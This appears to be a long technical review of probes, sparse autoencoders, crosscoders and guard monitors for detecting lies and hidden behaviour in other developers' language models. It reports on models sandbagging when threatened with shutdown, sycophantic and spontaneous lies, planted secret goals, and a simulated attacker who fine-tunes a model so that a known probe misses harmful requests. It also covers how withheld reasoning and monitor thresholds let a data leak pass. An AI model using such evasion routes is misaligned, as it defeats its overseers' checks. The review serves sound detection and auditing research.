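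Having the model write its own examples doesn't fully solve the problem, because most of its lies are still instructed. When Hollinsworth and colleagues compared each spontaneous lie with a truthful answer to the same prompt, probes trained on the model's own answers ranked the lie higher 61% of the time for the 8B model and 72% for the 70B model. For probes trained on outside answers, the figures were 54% and 53%. For instructed lies, they were 90% to 100%. At the threshold in use, the detector flagged 9% of the 8B model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the 70B model's. But many of the missed lies were subtle. In one case, the "deceptive" answer disclosed a security breach in nearly the same words as the truthful one, so some of the missed answers may have been mislabeled as lies.

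Luikham found a much stronger signal in Llama-3.1-70B. Probes trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous ones, compared with 0.981 for probes trained on spontaneous lies. Those trained on spontaneous lies had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed ones, so a small collection of spontaneous lies may be more useful than a large collection of instructed ones. Probes trained on instructed lies were poor at classifying the type of lie, correctly identifying only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions.

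Differences between the test sets probably explain much of the disagreement. Luikham sorted answers to many different scenarios into honest and deceptive groups, so the groups could differ in more than honesty. A probe on the last token of the prompt did barely better than chance, so the probes had probably not just learned which scenarios lead to lies. They could still have been responding to the wording of the answers, which is a much weaker cue in Hollinsworth's paired comparison of subtle lies.

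### Lies of a kind the detector hasn't seen

If the main problem were that the training text came from elsewhere, a detector trained on a model's own lies should generalise well. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They built 12 settings that push a model towards lying and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families.

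The researchers first asked a model each question neutrally and recorded its answer as its belief, to establish that it knew the truth. They then asked again under pressure and checked whether the new answer contradicted the first. GPT-5, which had access to the correct answers and other details of each case, reviewed the candidate examples and changed about a quarter of the labels.

The settings produce quite different behaviour. In one, a model playing a family's spokesperson denies a criminal conviction that it otherwise acknowledges. In another, a chess system that faces permanent shutdown if its rating gets too high sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, by picking a bad move, and then defends the move. A third setting gives the model examples in which a star marks the correct answer, then a question in which the star marks a wrong one. The model picks the starred answer and justifies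 it without mentioning the star. Other settings test whether models agree with a user's mistaken opinion or keep up a falsehood while playing a role.

The detector was the model itself, a Gemma-3 model fine-tuned to read a transcript and answer the question "Did you lie?" with A or B. Each training run used about 5,000 examples from half of the lie types and LoRA, a method that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. On those types, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other half, it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model that had not been fine-tuned. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and neither longer training nor a more varied mixture of lies closed the gap between the two halves.

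Simple prompting was a strong alternative to a trained detector. Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 without any training, while Gemma-3-27B scored 0.46 to 0.80, depending on the type of lie and the wording of the question. Models also did better when asked whether "the assistant" had lied than when asked about themselves.

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure. The first is that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. In the star setting, the part of the computation that writes the justification may have no information about the star's influence, in which case the model is making up a plausible reason without hiding anything. The other two apply earlier warnings from Smith and his co-authors to these settings. An unsure model that drifts towards the user's opinion may be acting on reflex, and a model playing a press officer may be sincere within the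 role.

In all three cases, a detector can still do well in training by learning what each setting looks like. The transfer results fit this explanation. Detectors trained on false denials of ability in one task worked on chess sandbagging, which also involves a claimed inability, while detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. But Hopkins and colleagues did not examine the detectors' internal workings, so they can't say how much each explanation contributes. Access to one's own reasons is mainly a problem for a model judging itself, but doubtful labels would mislead any detector trained on them, including a probe.

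The experiment tests transfer between kinds of lie within a model, not between models. Because each detector judged lies told by the same model, neither a change of axes nor text written by a different model can explain the drop. A laboratory that refits its detector perfectly on a rival's model would still have this problem whenever that model lies in a way the training examples don't cover. With an unfamiliar model, the laboratory wouldn't know in advance which kinds of lie its examples miss.

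The results are more encouraging for reusing the procedure. The sandbagging scenarios made every tested model lie more than 76% of the time, so a laboratory can probably use them to collect examples of that kind of lie from a new model. Other settings produced lies less often, and the sycophancy settings did so less than about a third of the time.

### What the probe learns instead

Linear probes have the same weakness. Three deception datasets from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, contain answers by Llama-3.3-70B and cover role-play, insider trading and sandbagging. Probe results on five smaller Llama and Gemma models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, directly test imported examples because none of these models wrote the answers they read. Probes tested on the dataset they were trained on had average AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.91, depending on the model. When the test dataset was different,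 the average across all 30 combinations was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing.

Probes trained on role-play ranked sandbagging examples backwards, scoring between 0.157 and 0.273. Reversing the scores would have given 0.73 to 0.84, but a laboratory would need labelled sandbagging examples to know to do this. Probes trained and tested on sandbagging scored at least 0.99, even on the 1B model. Such a small model seems unlikely to have a near-perfect internal signal for a larger model's deliberate mistakes, so the probe may well have learned a shortcut in the multiple-choice format.

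*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) identified such shortcuts in probes for harmful requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from their training datasets, but they often failed completely on new datasets. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B fell from 99.4% accuracy to 0.4% on AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases was nearly as accurate as the probes on the original datasets.

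To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request but keep the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless sentences. When GPT-4o rephrased the sentences to break the pattern, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes also reacted to alarming words, flagging 40% to 80% of innocent questions such as how to kill a Python process.

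Probes can learn more than vocabulary, however. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests contain the same alarming words. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on held-out types of prompt, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that had only the text. On prompts from another benchmark, the probes' lead was 0.03 to 0.20. A laboratory can run this comparison whenever it refits a probe to a new model. If the text classifier does equally well, the probe's access to activations adds nothing.

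Small datasets make shortcuts hard to avoid. A linear probe on 4,096 numbers can almost always separate up to 4,097 training examples perfectly, whatever their labels. Many different sets of weights then fit equally well, and researchers can't tell from the training data which of them tracks deception. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can contain many usable directions. They trained a deception probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained another, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds for a 3B Qwen model and nearly 100 for a 14B one.

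The same study shows why a procedure that works on one model can fail on another. Each of six Qwen-based models wrote arguments for right and wrong answers to exam questions, and Boxo and colleagues fitted a probe to each model's own arguments. Accuracy was near chance for the 1.5B models, 70% to 80% for ordinary models with at least 7 billion parameters, and above 90% for a 7B model trained for reasoning. Size may not be the direct cause. A judge model classified only 66.5% of the smallest ordinary model's answers as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the 14B model, so the small models may have produced worse examples. No minimum size applies to every dataset, since detection on the sandbagging data was nearly perfect even for a 1B model.

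Probes trained on the same data can also perform differently on models of similar size. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on MASK, a dataset of lies told under pressure, and tested them on their own conversations. The probes transferred reasonably well on Llama models. On Qwen models, a threshold that caught 90% of the lies also flagged more than 30% of the truthful answers. Anyone who had tested only Llama models would have badly underestimated the false alarms on Qwen.

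### Choosing which directions a probe may use

If the activations contain a general deception signal as well as the shortcuts, the laboratory might be able to stop the probe from relying on the shortcuts. Yoo and Skapars tried this in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), using Llama-3.1-8B and Apollo's datasets. They trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging and two insider-trading sets, one about what the model reports and one about whether it later confirms the truth.

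An ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.706 on the insider-trading reports and 0.606 on sandbagging. The researchers also calculated the 100 principal components of the role-play activations, which are the directions along which those activations vary most. They used labelled examples from each test set to choose the components that transferred best, but fitted the weights only on role-play examples. With about 15 components, the AUROC rose to 0.929 on the reports and 0.832 on sandbagging, close to what probes trained on those datasets achieve. The role-play data therefore contained enough information to fit a good detector, but the ordinary probe had relied on the wrong directions.

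A laboratory facing an unknown kind of lie can't run this search because it has no labelled examples. Yoo and Skapars instead showed a language model the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, and the model described the difference and rated how likely it was to matter in other situations. A probe restricted to the 19 best-rated components reached 0.881 on the insider-trading reports, recovering 78% of the possible improvement. On sandbagging it reached only 0.662, recovering 25%. The third test set was uninformative because the ordinary probe already did well there.

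This is a real improvement for very little extra data, and a laboratory could repeat the process on any open-weight model. But the evidence comes from one model and one training set, and the method helped less on sandbagging, the dataset that differs most from role-play. Small choices can also change the score a lot. On the same model and pair of datasets, the probe in the five-model test scored 0.157, while the ordinary probe of Yoo and Skapars scored 0.606. One difference is that the first probe used a layer about a quarter of the way through the model, while the second used a layer near the middle that earlier work had found best for transfer between datasets.

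### Probes on fine-tuned versions of a model

Many open-weight models are modified versions of earlier ones. A laboratory with a working probe for the original may not need to refit it for the new model, because fine-tuning starts from the original weights and the new model keeps most of the original's internal representations.

Tsatsos took harmful-request probes trained on four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 series and applied them to two models derived from each. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on about 800,000 examples curated with its R1 model. The probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by −0.011 to +0.027, even though the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees.

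Those rotations do less damage than one might expect. If the scores of safe and unsafe prompts form two bell curves of equal width, a probe that is off by an angle θ keeps a fraction cos θ of the distance between them. The AUROC depends on that distance *d*, measured in standard deviations:

AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For the reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B, a newly trained probe had an AUROC of 0.930, so *d* is about 2.1. The 35-degree rotation should reduce *d* to about 1.7 and the AUROC to 0.89, and the old probe scored 0.897. Between unrelated models, where the cosine is usually close to zero, the same formula gives an AUROC of about 0.5.

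Duan had worse results with Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. After LoRA fine-tuning, 43% of the frozen probes lost at least 0.05 of AUROC, compared with about 2% after quantization. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost that much, but only 8% of those trained on XSTest did. Duan's results conflict less with Tsatsos's than they seem to, because Tsatsos also used XSTest and chose the best layer for each model, while Duan counted six layers regardless of how good they were. Still, Bakker and Louizos found that standard XSTest probes clearly deteriorated after fine-tuning on refusals.

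In Duan's experiments, new probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information had usually moved rather than disappeared. In a targeted test, translating the updated activations back to the original coordinates repaired all 111 failed probes without any new labels.

A detector's false positive rate can change sharply after a model update even when its AUROC barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the model with a released update. In 18 tests covering 16 updates, the AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, but the false positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by at least half in another. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 1.3 standard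 deviations is enough to produce that increase, and the AUROC stays the same if harmful scores shift by the same amount.

Translating the activations did not reliably fix the threshold. With a ridge-regression map, the false positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts, which requires no new harmful examples, brought the rate back to its target in the nine tests Shire and Kim report.

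The laboratory can also leave the probe on the original model and run the modified model's answers through that model. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this after fine-tuning Llama models. For the 8B and 70B models, they also trained new probes on the fine-tuned models' activations, and the rate of undetected lies was the same as with the original probes, within experimental error. However, their fine-tuning kept each model close to the original. The method is also limited because the original model's activations can reflect only the text the modified model wrote.

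These tests all involve ordinary updates, but someone who publishes a modified model might want it to escape detection. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who knows the probe and controls the update. The attacker tried to hide one of three categories of harmful request and succeeded for one category, in three of five training runs. Neither the overall AUROC nor an estimate of the false positive rate from harmless prompts revealed the attack. Shire and Kim later added a test on labelled harmful prompts from all three categories, which caught every successful attack.

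## Finding features that two models share and features only one has

A probe can find only the kinds of behaviour that its developer has labelled. Another company's model may have behaviours that the probe's developer never thought to look for, and refitting the probe on the old labels won't reveal them. Researchers have therefore developed methods that list a model's features without labels, and methods that compare the features of two models.

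### A dictionary for one model

The usual way to make such a list is to train a sparse autoencoder. The method assumes that a model represents each concept as a direction in its activation space, and that it has many more concepts than its activations have numbers. The concepts can share the space because only a few of them are active at once. A sparse autoencoder turns an activation **h** into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from that list:

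**f** = σ(*W***h** + **b**)

**ĥ** = f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + … + fₘ**d**ₘ + **c**

Here σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and many versions also keep only the *k* largest. The directions **d**₁ to **d**ₘ make up the dictionary. Training adjusts the directions, the matrix *W* and the constants so that the rebuilt activation **ĥ** comes as close as possible to **h**.

The limit on active features makes the directions meaningful. Suppose each activation is two numbers and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). The activation (1.4, 1.4) could be written as (0.7, 0.7) at strength 2, or as (1, 0) and (0, 1) at strength 1.4 each. If only one feature may be active, the autoencoder has to use (0.7, 0.7). When a model uses few concepts at a time, the limit favours directions that match its concepts.

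Each feature starts with only a number. To label it, researchers collect the texts on which it is strongest and ask a language model to describe what those texts have in common. A typical dictionary has more than 100,000 features, so labelling is a large part of the cost, and laboratories would rather not repeat it for every model they examine.

### Carrying the dictionary to another model

Chen and colleagues reused dictionaries with the affine maps they had fitted between small and large models of the same family. Let model A be the one with a dictionary and B the new one. One map turns B's activations into A's, **h**_A ≈ *M***h**_B + **p**, and another goes the opposite way, **h**_B ≈ *N***h**_A + **q**. An activation from B goes through *M*, then through A's autoencoder, then back through *N*. Written out, this is

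**f** = σ(*WM***h**_B + *W***p** + **b**)

**ĥ**_B = f₁*N***d**₁ + … + fₘ*N***d**ₘ + *N***c** + **q**

which is another sparse autoencoder, now for B. Feature number 500 keeps its number and its label, and its direction in B is *N***d**₅₀₀.

The transferred dictionaries described the larger models poorly. The table shows how much of the variation in the activations each dictionary failed to reproduce, and how much the model's prediction loss rose when the rebuilt activations replaced the real ones.

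| Models | Unexplained, small model | Unexplained, large model after transfer | Rise in loss, small model | Rise in loss, large model after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M → 160M | 17% | 52% | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small → medium | 11% | 39% | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2 2B → 9B | 21% | 42% | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Part of the loss is unavoidable because every activation has passed through the smaller model's space. Pythia-70M's activations have 512 numbers and Pythia-160M's have 768, so the transferred features can cover at most 512 of the 768 dimensions.

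The transferred dictionary was much more useful as a starting point for further training. An autoencoder that started from the transferred weights needed 30% to 50% less compute than one that started from random weights to explain about 90% of the variance in Pythia-160M. Fitting the maps took only about 1% as much compute as a full training run. The laboratory must already have a dictionary for the smaller model to get this saving, and the saving disappeared for small dictionaries, which take little compute to train anyway.

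In GPT-2, features for sentence structure, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while features for meaning tended to transfer either very well or very badly. One reason may be that a map fitted to ordinary text loses rare concepts. Chen and colleagues took directions that make Gemma-2-2B answer in a given language and mapped them to Gemma-2-9B. The mapped German direction produced German in 83% of replies, compared with 85% for the 9B model's own direction. The mapped Greek direction produced Greek in 4% of replies, compared with 87% for the model's own. Languages that are common in web text generally did better, which fits this explanation. Most features of interest to a safety team concern meaning, and many are rare, so they may transfer poorly.

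### One dictionary for two models

A transferred dictionary can contain only A's features. To find features that B has and A lacks, the laboratory also has to train on B's activations. For a model and its fine-tuned version, it can subtract one model's activations from the other's and train an autoencoder on the differences. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) tests this method among others. The subtraction would be meaningless for unrelated models because their axes differ.

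Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024, avoid the problem by learning one list of feature strengths for both models. Each feature has a direction **d**ᵢᴬ in model A and a separate direction **d**ᵢᴮ in model B. Leaving out the constants, a common version computes

**f** = σ(½(*W*_A**h**_A + *W*_B**h**_B))

**ĥ**_A = Σ fᵢ**d**ᵢᴬ and **ĥ**_B = Σ fᵢ**d**ᵢᴮ

and training minimises the sum of the two errors, ‖**h**_A − **ĥ**_A‖² + ‖**h**_B − **ĥ**_B‖². The two activations must come from the same point in the same text, even though the models may split it differently. If A has one token for "1989" and B has "198" and "9", the researchers widen B's window until the text matches and use the activation at the last token of each window.

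The length of a feature's directions indicates which model uses it. The relative decoder norm is

Rᵢ = ‖**d**ᵢᴬ‖ / (‖**d**ᵢᴬ‖ + ‖**d**ᵢᴮ‖)

so a value near 0.5 suggests a shared feature, a value near 1 one that only A has, and a value near 0 one that only B has. In practice, the standard crosscoder favours shared features. Suppose it has room for one more feature. A shared concept that reduces the error by 1 in each model lowers the total by 2, so a concept that only B has must reduce B's error by more than 2 to be worth the space. As a result, the features a safety team most wants to see are the ones most likely to be missing.

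Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, changed the design to counter this. Their dedicated-feature crosscoder divides the dictionary in advance into a set *I*_A reserved for A, a set *I*_B reserved for B, and a shared set *I*_S. Only the permitted features take part in rebuilding each model's activations:

*L* = ‖**h**_A − Σ fᵢ**d**ᵢᴬ‖² + ‖**h**_B − Σ fᵢ**d**ᵢᴮ‖² + α*L*_aux

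where the first sum runs over *I*_A and *I*_S, and the second over *I*_B and *I*_S. The last term revives features that have stopped activating. A feature reserved for B gains nothing from describing A, so it no longer competes with shared concepts for its place.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on artificial data with known answers. They created 2,048 concepts as random directions, made 51 of them exclusive to each model, and scrambled model B's directions with a random affine map. After training on 800 million pairs of activations, the new crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the standard one did, especially when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts. It usually also produced more false positives, which were either shared concepts placed in a reserved set or features that matched no concept. They consider this a good trade for safety work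 because researchers can check the false positives but not the features the crosscoder misses. This argument holds only if there are few enough candidates to check. The artificial models are also easier to compare than real ones, because an affine map relates their shared concepts exactly.

### Comparing real models

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. For each pair, they trained a dictionary of 131,072 features on 100 million aligned pairs of activations from near the middle of the models. Half the activations came from web pages and half from chats. About 200 features were active at a time, and 5% of the features were reserved for each model. Collecting activations took about a day on three H100 processors and training took another day on one, so a well-equipped laboratory could repeat this for every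 major open-weight release. Labelling took about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 for each comparison.

A list of differences is only as good as the match between the shared features. To check the match, they took three persona vectors from Llama. A persona vector is a direction that makes a model show a character trait, here being evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up. They found the ten shared features whose Llama directions were closest to the vector **v**_A, and averaged the same features' Qwen directions:

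**v**_B = Σ wᵢ**d**ᵢᴮ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = cos(**d**ᵢᴬ, **v**_A)

None of the vectors was a copy of a dictionary feature, as the highest cosine similarity was 0.38. When Jiralerspong and Bricken added the translated vectors to Qwen's activations, Qwen flattered the user, wrote manipulative replies or invented Nobel Prize winners, much as Llama had done with the originals. This is good evidence that the shared features correspond at least roughly. But the evidence is example replies rather than measured rates, and it doesn't show whether a translated vector would be precise enough to detect a trait. The features closest to the "making things up" vector had labels such as formal writing and corporate language, so some of what carried over may have been style.

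The comparisons produced a few features with clear effects on behaviour. The table shows what happened when the researchers strengthened or weakened each one.

| Model | Feature | Strengthened | Weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese Communist Party alignment | Propaganda-like answers about Tiananmen Square and similar subjects | Fuller answers, including to questions the model had refused |
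| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism | Strong claims of American superiority | No clear effect |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Copyright refusal | Refusals of harmless requests, such as a sandwich recipe | Attempts to reproduce protected text, mostly inaccurate |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Chinese Communist Party alignment | Propaganda-like answers | Less censorship |

Qwen also had narrower features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad, and GPT-OSS had one that made it call itself ChatGPT. The copyright feature may be the most encouraging result for auditors, because the researchers hadn't known about that difference beforehand, while earlier work had led them to expect the political features. The DeepSeek result is weaker confirmation than it seems, since DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B.

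### How far to trust the named features

Steering provides the best support for the features' names. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the main features on 30 prompts at each of many strengths, and Claude rated the replies. The party-alignment feature changed Qwen's answers in both directions while they stayed coherent, but steering had almost no effect on Llama. This would be hard to explain if the feature merely responded to Chinese politics as a subject.

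The automatic label alone would not have shown this. The label for the party-alignment feature begins "Terms and phrases related to Chinese human rights issues, political dissent" and goes on to mention the persecution of activists and religious groups. A feature with that label could just as well belong to a model that criticises the government freely. Labels describe the texts that activate a feature, and a text about censorship can activate the same feature whether the model is about to discuss censorship or practise it. A laboratory that screened an external model by labels alone could easily misjudge what its features do.

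The evidence for the narrower political features is less direct. On the researchers' scale, a strength of 1 adds a feature at the highest level it reached anywhere in the training data. The Taiwan example uses a strength of 3 and the lending example 2.5, both far outside the model's normal range. These examples show which ideas are connected to the features, but give little evidence of how often the features affect ordinary replies.

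Showing that a feature is exclusive to one model is harder. Jiralerspong and Bricken score exclusivity by translating a feature's direction from one model to the other, using an affine map fitted separately from the crosscoder. They then steer each model with its own version of the direction and have Claude rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so the least similar effects score 5. Features from the reserved sets scored 5 more often than the 500 most one-sided features from a standard crosscoder, so the new design seems to help.

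But a high score can also mean that the map failed. One Llama feature with the maximum score made Llama talk about floating islands, while its translation made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user", though Qwen surely has some representation of islands. A random sample of other features with the maximum score included ones for hiking trails, winter weather, leap years and the Django web framework. Maps fitted to general text often lose specific concepts, as the Greek example showed, and every such loss raises the exclusivity score. The score is therefore better evidence that a feature resists linear translation than that the other model lacks the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken make a similar distinction, noting that Llama may well have the concept of party alignment but no single direction that plays the same role.

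The full list of reserved features supports the same conclusion. Of the 6,553 features reserved for Qwen, 5,129 were active and had labels that passed an automatic test. Claude flagged 251 of these as possibly important, along with 351 of Llama's. Most of the flagged features concerned general subjects such as violence, sexual content and hacking, and similar features often appeared for both models. Hacking tools, for example, accounted for 51 of Qwen's flagged features and 35 of Llama's, although the two models refuse requests for them in similar ways. The models may implement the same behaviour differently, or the crosscoder may have split shared concepts in two. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) criticises both methods of finding exclusive features, relative norm and reserved sets, because many of the features they identify correspond to shared concepts.

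Repeated training runs also gave different lists of features. The party-alignment feature appeared in all five runs, three with 5% reserved sets and two with smaller ones. American exceptionalism appeared in four of the five. The features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending each appeared in only two of the three 5% runs, and one about the origins of COVID-19 appeared in only one. The standard crosscoder found a broad version of the party-alignment feature, but 1,897 other features had more extreme relative norms, so anyone who checked only the top thousand would have missed it. A single comparison that finds nothing alarming is therefore weak evidence that the external model is harmless.

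### What a dictionary from home leaves out

If the laboratory skips the crosscoder and examines an external model with a dictionary learned only from its own model, the dictionary has no entry for features that only the external model represents. Some of such a feature's contribution to the activation becomes reconstruction error, which nobody has labelled. If the feature's direction overlaps with a familiar one, the rest appears as extra strength in the familiar feature, and a new behaviour could be reported under that feature's label.

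Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, try to use the error left when one model's activations are predicted from features learned on other models. They train one dictionary of features on a panel of four models from different developers, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For a new model, they compute the feature strengths from the panel's activations on the same text and fit only a linear decoder that predicts the new model's activations. They then train a second sparse autoencoder on the part the decoder failed to predict. The dictionary left 53% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B unexplained when Qwen was in the panel, and 73% when it wasn't. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 35% and 59%.

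Wu and Che interpret the increase as a measure of how much of a model lies outside the panel. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *SharedSAE*. They trained a shared dictionary on models with about a billion parameters from four developers, then attached new models to it in several ways. The table shows the variance each method explained as a share of the variance explained by a sparse autoencoder trained only on the new model.

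| Method of attaching the new model | Gemma-3 | Qwen3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Affine map into one of the original models | 69% | 67% |
| Linear decoder only | 80% | 88% |
| New encoder and decoder | 98% | 97% |

The most successful method keeps the features' numbering and labels fixed but gives the new model its own encoder and its own directions. The new model's encoder is trained to activate the same features as the original models on the same text. This closed nearly the whole gap, so the dictionary could already represent most of what the simpler methods missed. Much of the error in Wu and Che's study, and in the transferred dictionaries of Chen and colleagues, may also come from how the model was attached. Wu and Che used much larger models, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

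Labels that clearly described a feature in one model usually fitted it in the others too, but few features had such a clear label. About 11% of the combinations of label and model passed the test, much as for separate dictionaries. The features' effects on behaviour matched less closely, and scores for how strongly a feature influences the output had a correlation of only 0.48 between models. A laboratory could therefore reuse a label as a hypothesis about what activates a feature, but would have to test the feature's effect again in each model.

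A dictionary that explains 98% of the variance can still miss important features, since rare features hardly affect the variance. Crosscoders can miss rare features too. Jiralerspong and Bricken count a feature as dead if it stays inactive for 10 million tokens, so a crosscoder trained on 100 million tokens could easily fail to learn behaviour that depends on a very rare trigger. The differences in behaviour that they single out concern politics, copyright or the model's identity, all of which ordinary prompts can reveal. Nobody has yet shown that a crosscoder between two developers' models can find hidden deception.

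Wu and Che came closer by fine-tuning Mistral and Qwen to have a secret goal of promoting a fictional dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's astronomy, or advocating for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They then ranked features by how much more active they were in transcripts that showed the behaviour than in ordinary ones. In the autoencoder trained on the prediction errors, a feature for the planted goal ranked first. On Mistral, the best relevant feature ranked 12th on average in an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 9th in a standard crosscoder. Removing what the panel explains made the planted goal easier to isolate. But the ranking requires transcripts in which the model already shows the behaviour, so an auditor who didn't know what to look for couldn't have produced it.

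Wu and Che also applied the method to Qwen2.5 without planting anything. On political prompts, it found a group of features about emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting public order before individual rights. Suppressing them cut refusals on one set of political prompts from 100% to 64%, and law-and-order framing on another from 100% to 42%, while 100 unrelated prompts were essentially unaffected. This gives some independent support to the political features that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in Qwen3. But the result depends heavily on which models are compared. All four models in the panel came from Western developers, and Wu and Che point out that a panel with models more like Qwen might have absorbed the same features. Similarly, if a laboratory's own model shares a fault with the external one, a crosscoder will put that fault among the shared features, and a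 search for differences will miss it.

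## Monitors and classifiers that read another model's text

A developer can run a guard classifier or monitor on any model's text output. The tool splits the text into its own tokens and computes its own activations, so the other model's internal axes and number of layers don't matter.

The tool's accuracy can still change, because models write different texts. A guard's false positive rate on a model M is

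FPR(M) = Σ P_M(y) × g(y)

where the sum runs over harmless answers y, P_M(y) is the share of M's harmless answers that read exactly like y, and g(y) is 1 if the guard flags y and 0 if it doesn't. Switching models leaves g alone but changes P_M. Suppose a guard wrongly flags 1% of short refusals and 20% of long ones that explain why a request is dangerous. If 5% of the home model's refusals are long, the guard flags about 2% of them overall. If 40% of the rival's are long, it flags 8.6%. It treats each kind of refusal exactly as before but makes more than four times as many mistakes.

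### One response through a guard and a monitor

Suppose a rival's model runs a customer-service agent. A man writes in Portuguese that he is a customer's brother and needs her new address. The agent looks up her record, calls a tool that emails him the address, and replies "Pronto, já enviei" ("Done, I've sent it"). The rival withholds the model's reasoning and supplies a one-line summary, "Helping a relative with an account question". The laboratory wants its tools to detect that the agent has leaked private data.

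The guard classifier receives a template containing a list of forbidden categories, the user's message and the answer. The first error can happen when software fills in the template. If the software copies only the visible reply, the guard gets a harmless sentence. If it includes the tool call, the guard has to interpret code in a syntax that its training data may not have included. The list may also lack a relevant category. A guard with no category for privacy will pass the leak even though it has applied its list correctly.

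The guard then has to choose between two words, and software converts its raw scores for them into a probability:

P(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

This probability can depend heavily on the user's message, even when the guard's task is to judge the answer. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested three versions of Meta's Llama Guard on conversations in which they had replaced the answers with a single space. On average, the guards rated these blank answers 62% to 63% likely to be safe after harmless requests, but only 16% to 29% after harmful ones. In the example, the brother's polite request would make the leak look safer. The same weakness could make a guard flag a proper refusal of a harmful request.

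The prompted monitor has a better chance of catching the leak, because it reads the whole transcript and a large general model has been trained on many languages and code formats. But it has to infer what the rival's tool does from its name and arguments, and it may lack information about whether the agent had permission to share addresses. The full reasoning might have contained doubts about the man's identity, while the summary makes the email seem routine. Even if the monitor rates the transcript 6 out of 10 for suspicion, a cut-off of 8 chosen on home transcripts will let the leak through.

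*Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that even with access to a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, different monitors can give highly inconsistent results. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as misbehaviour monitors, instructing monitors to give evidence reduced missed safety and permission violations but sharply increased false alarms. A monitor and prompt that work well on one model's reasoning therefore need to be tested again on another's, especially if the other model writes tersely or mixes languages. A laboratory can roughly estimate how much hidden reasoning would weaken its monitoring by deleting the reasoning from its own transcripts and running the monitor again.

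### New attacks and topics

A guard model may do badly on another developer's model because the requests are new, the conversation has an unfamiliar format, or that model writes its answers differently. These differences call for different remedies, but studies often change several of them at once.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guards, from Meta, Google, IBM, Alibaba and others, on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones, many of which gave a harmful request a business or research setting. No model answered the prompts, so differences in writing style between models can't explain the results. Every guard was less accurate on the new prompts. The published gaps range from 6.5 percentage points for IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B to 57.2 for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B.

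These gaps partly reflect a different mix of prompts. About 93% of the new prompts were harmful, compared with about 62% of the public ones. A guard that rarely flags anything gets most harmless prompts right, so its accuracy falls when they make up less of the test. Young also gives each guard's overall accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts, so we can roughly estimate its accuracy on harmful prompts alone. The last two columns show these estimates as ranges because the guard could have got any number of the new set's ten harmless prompts right.

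| Guard | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts | Harmful new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
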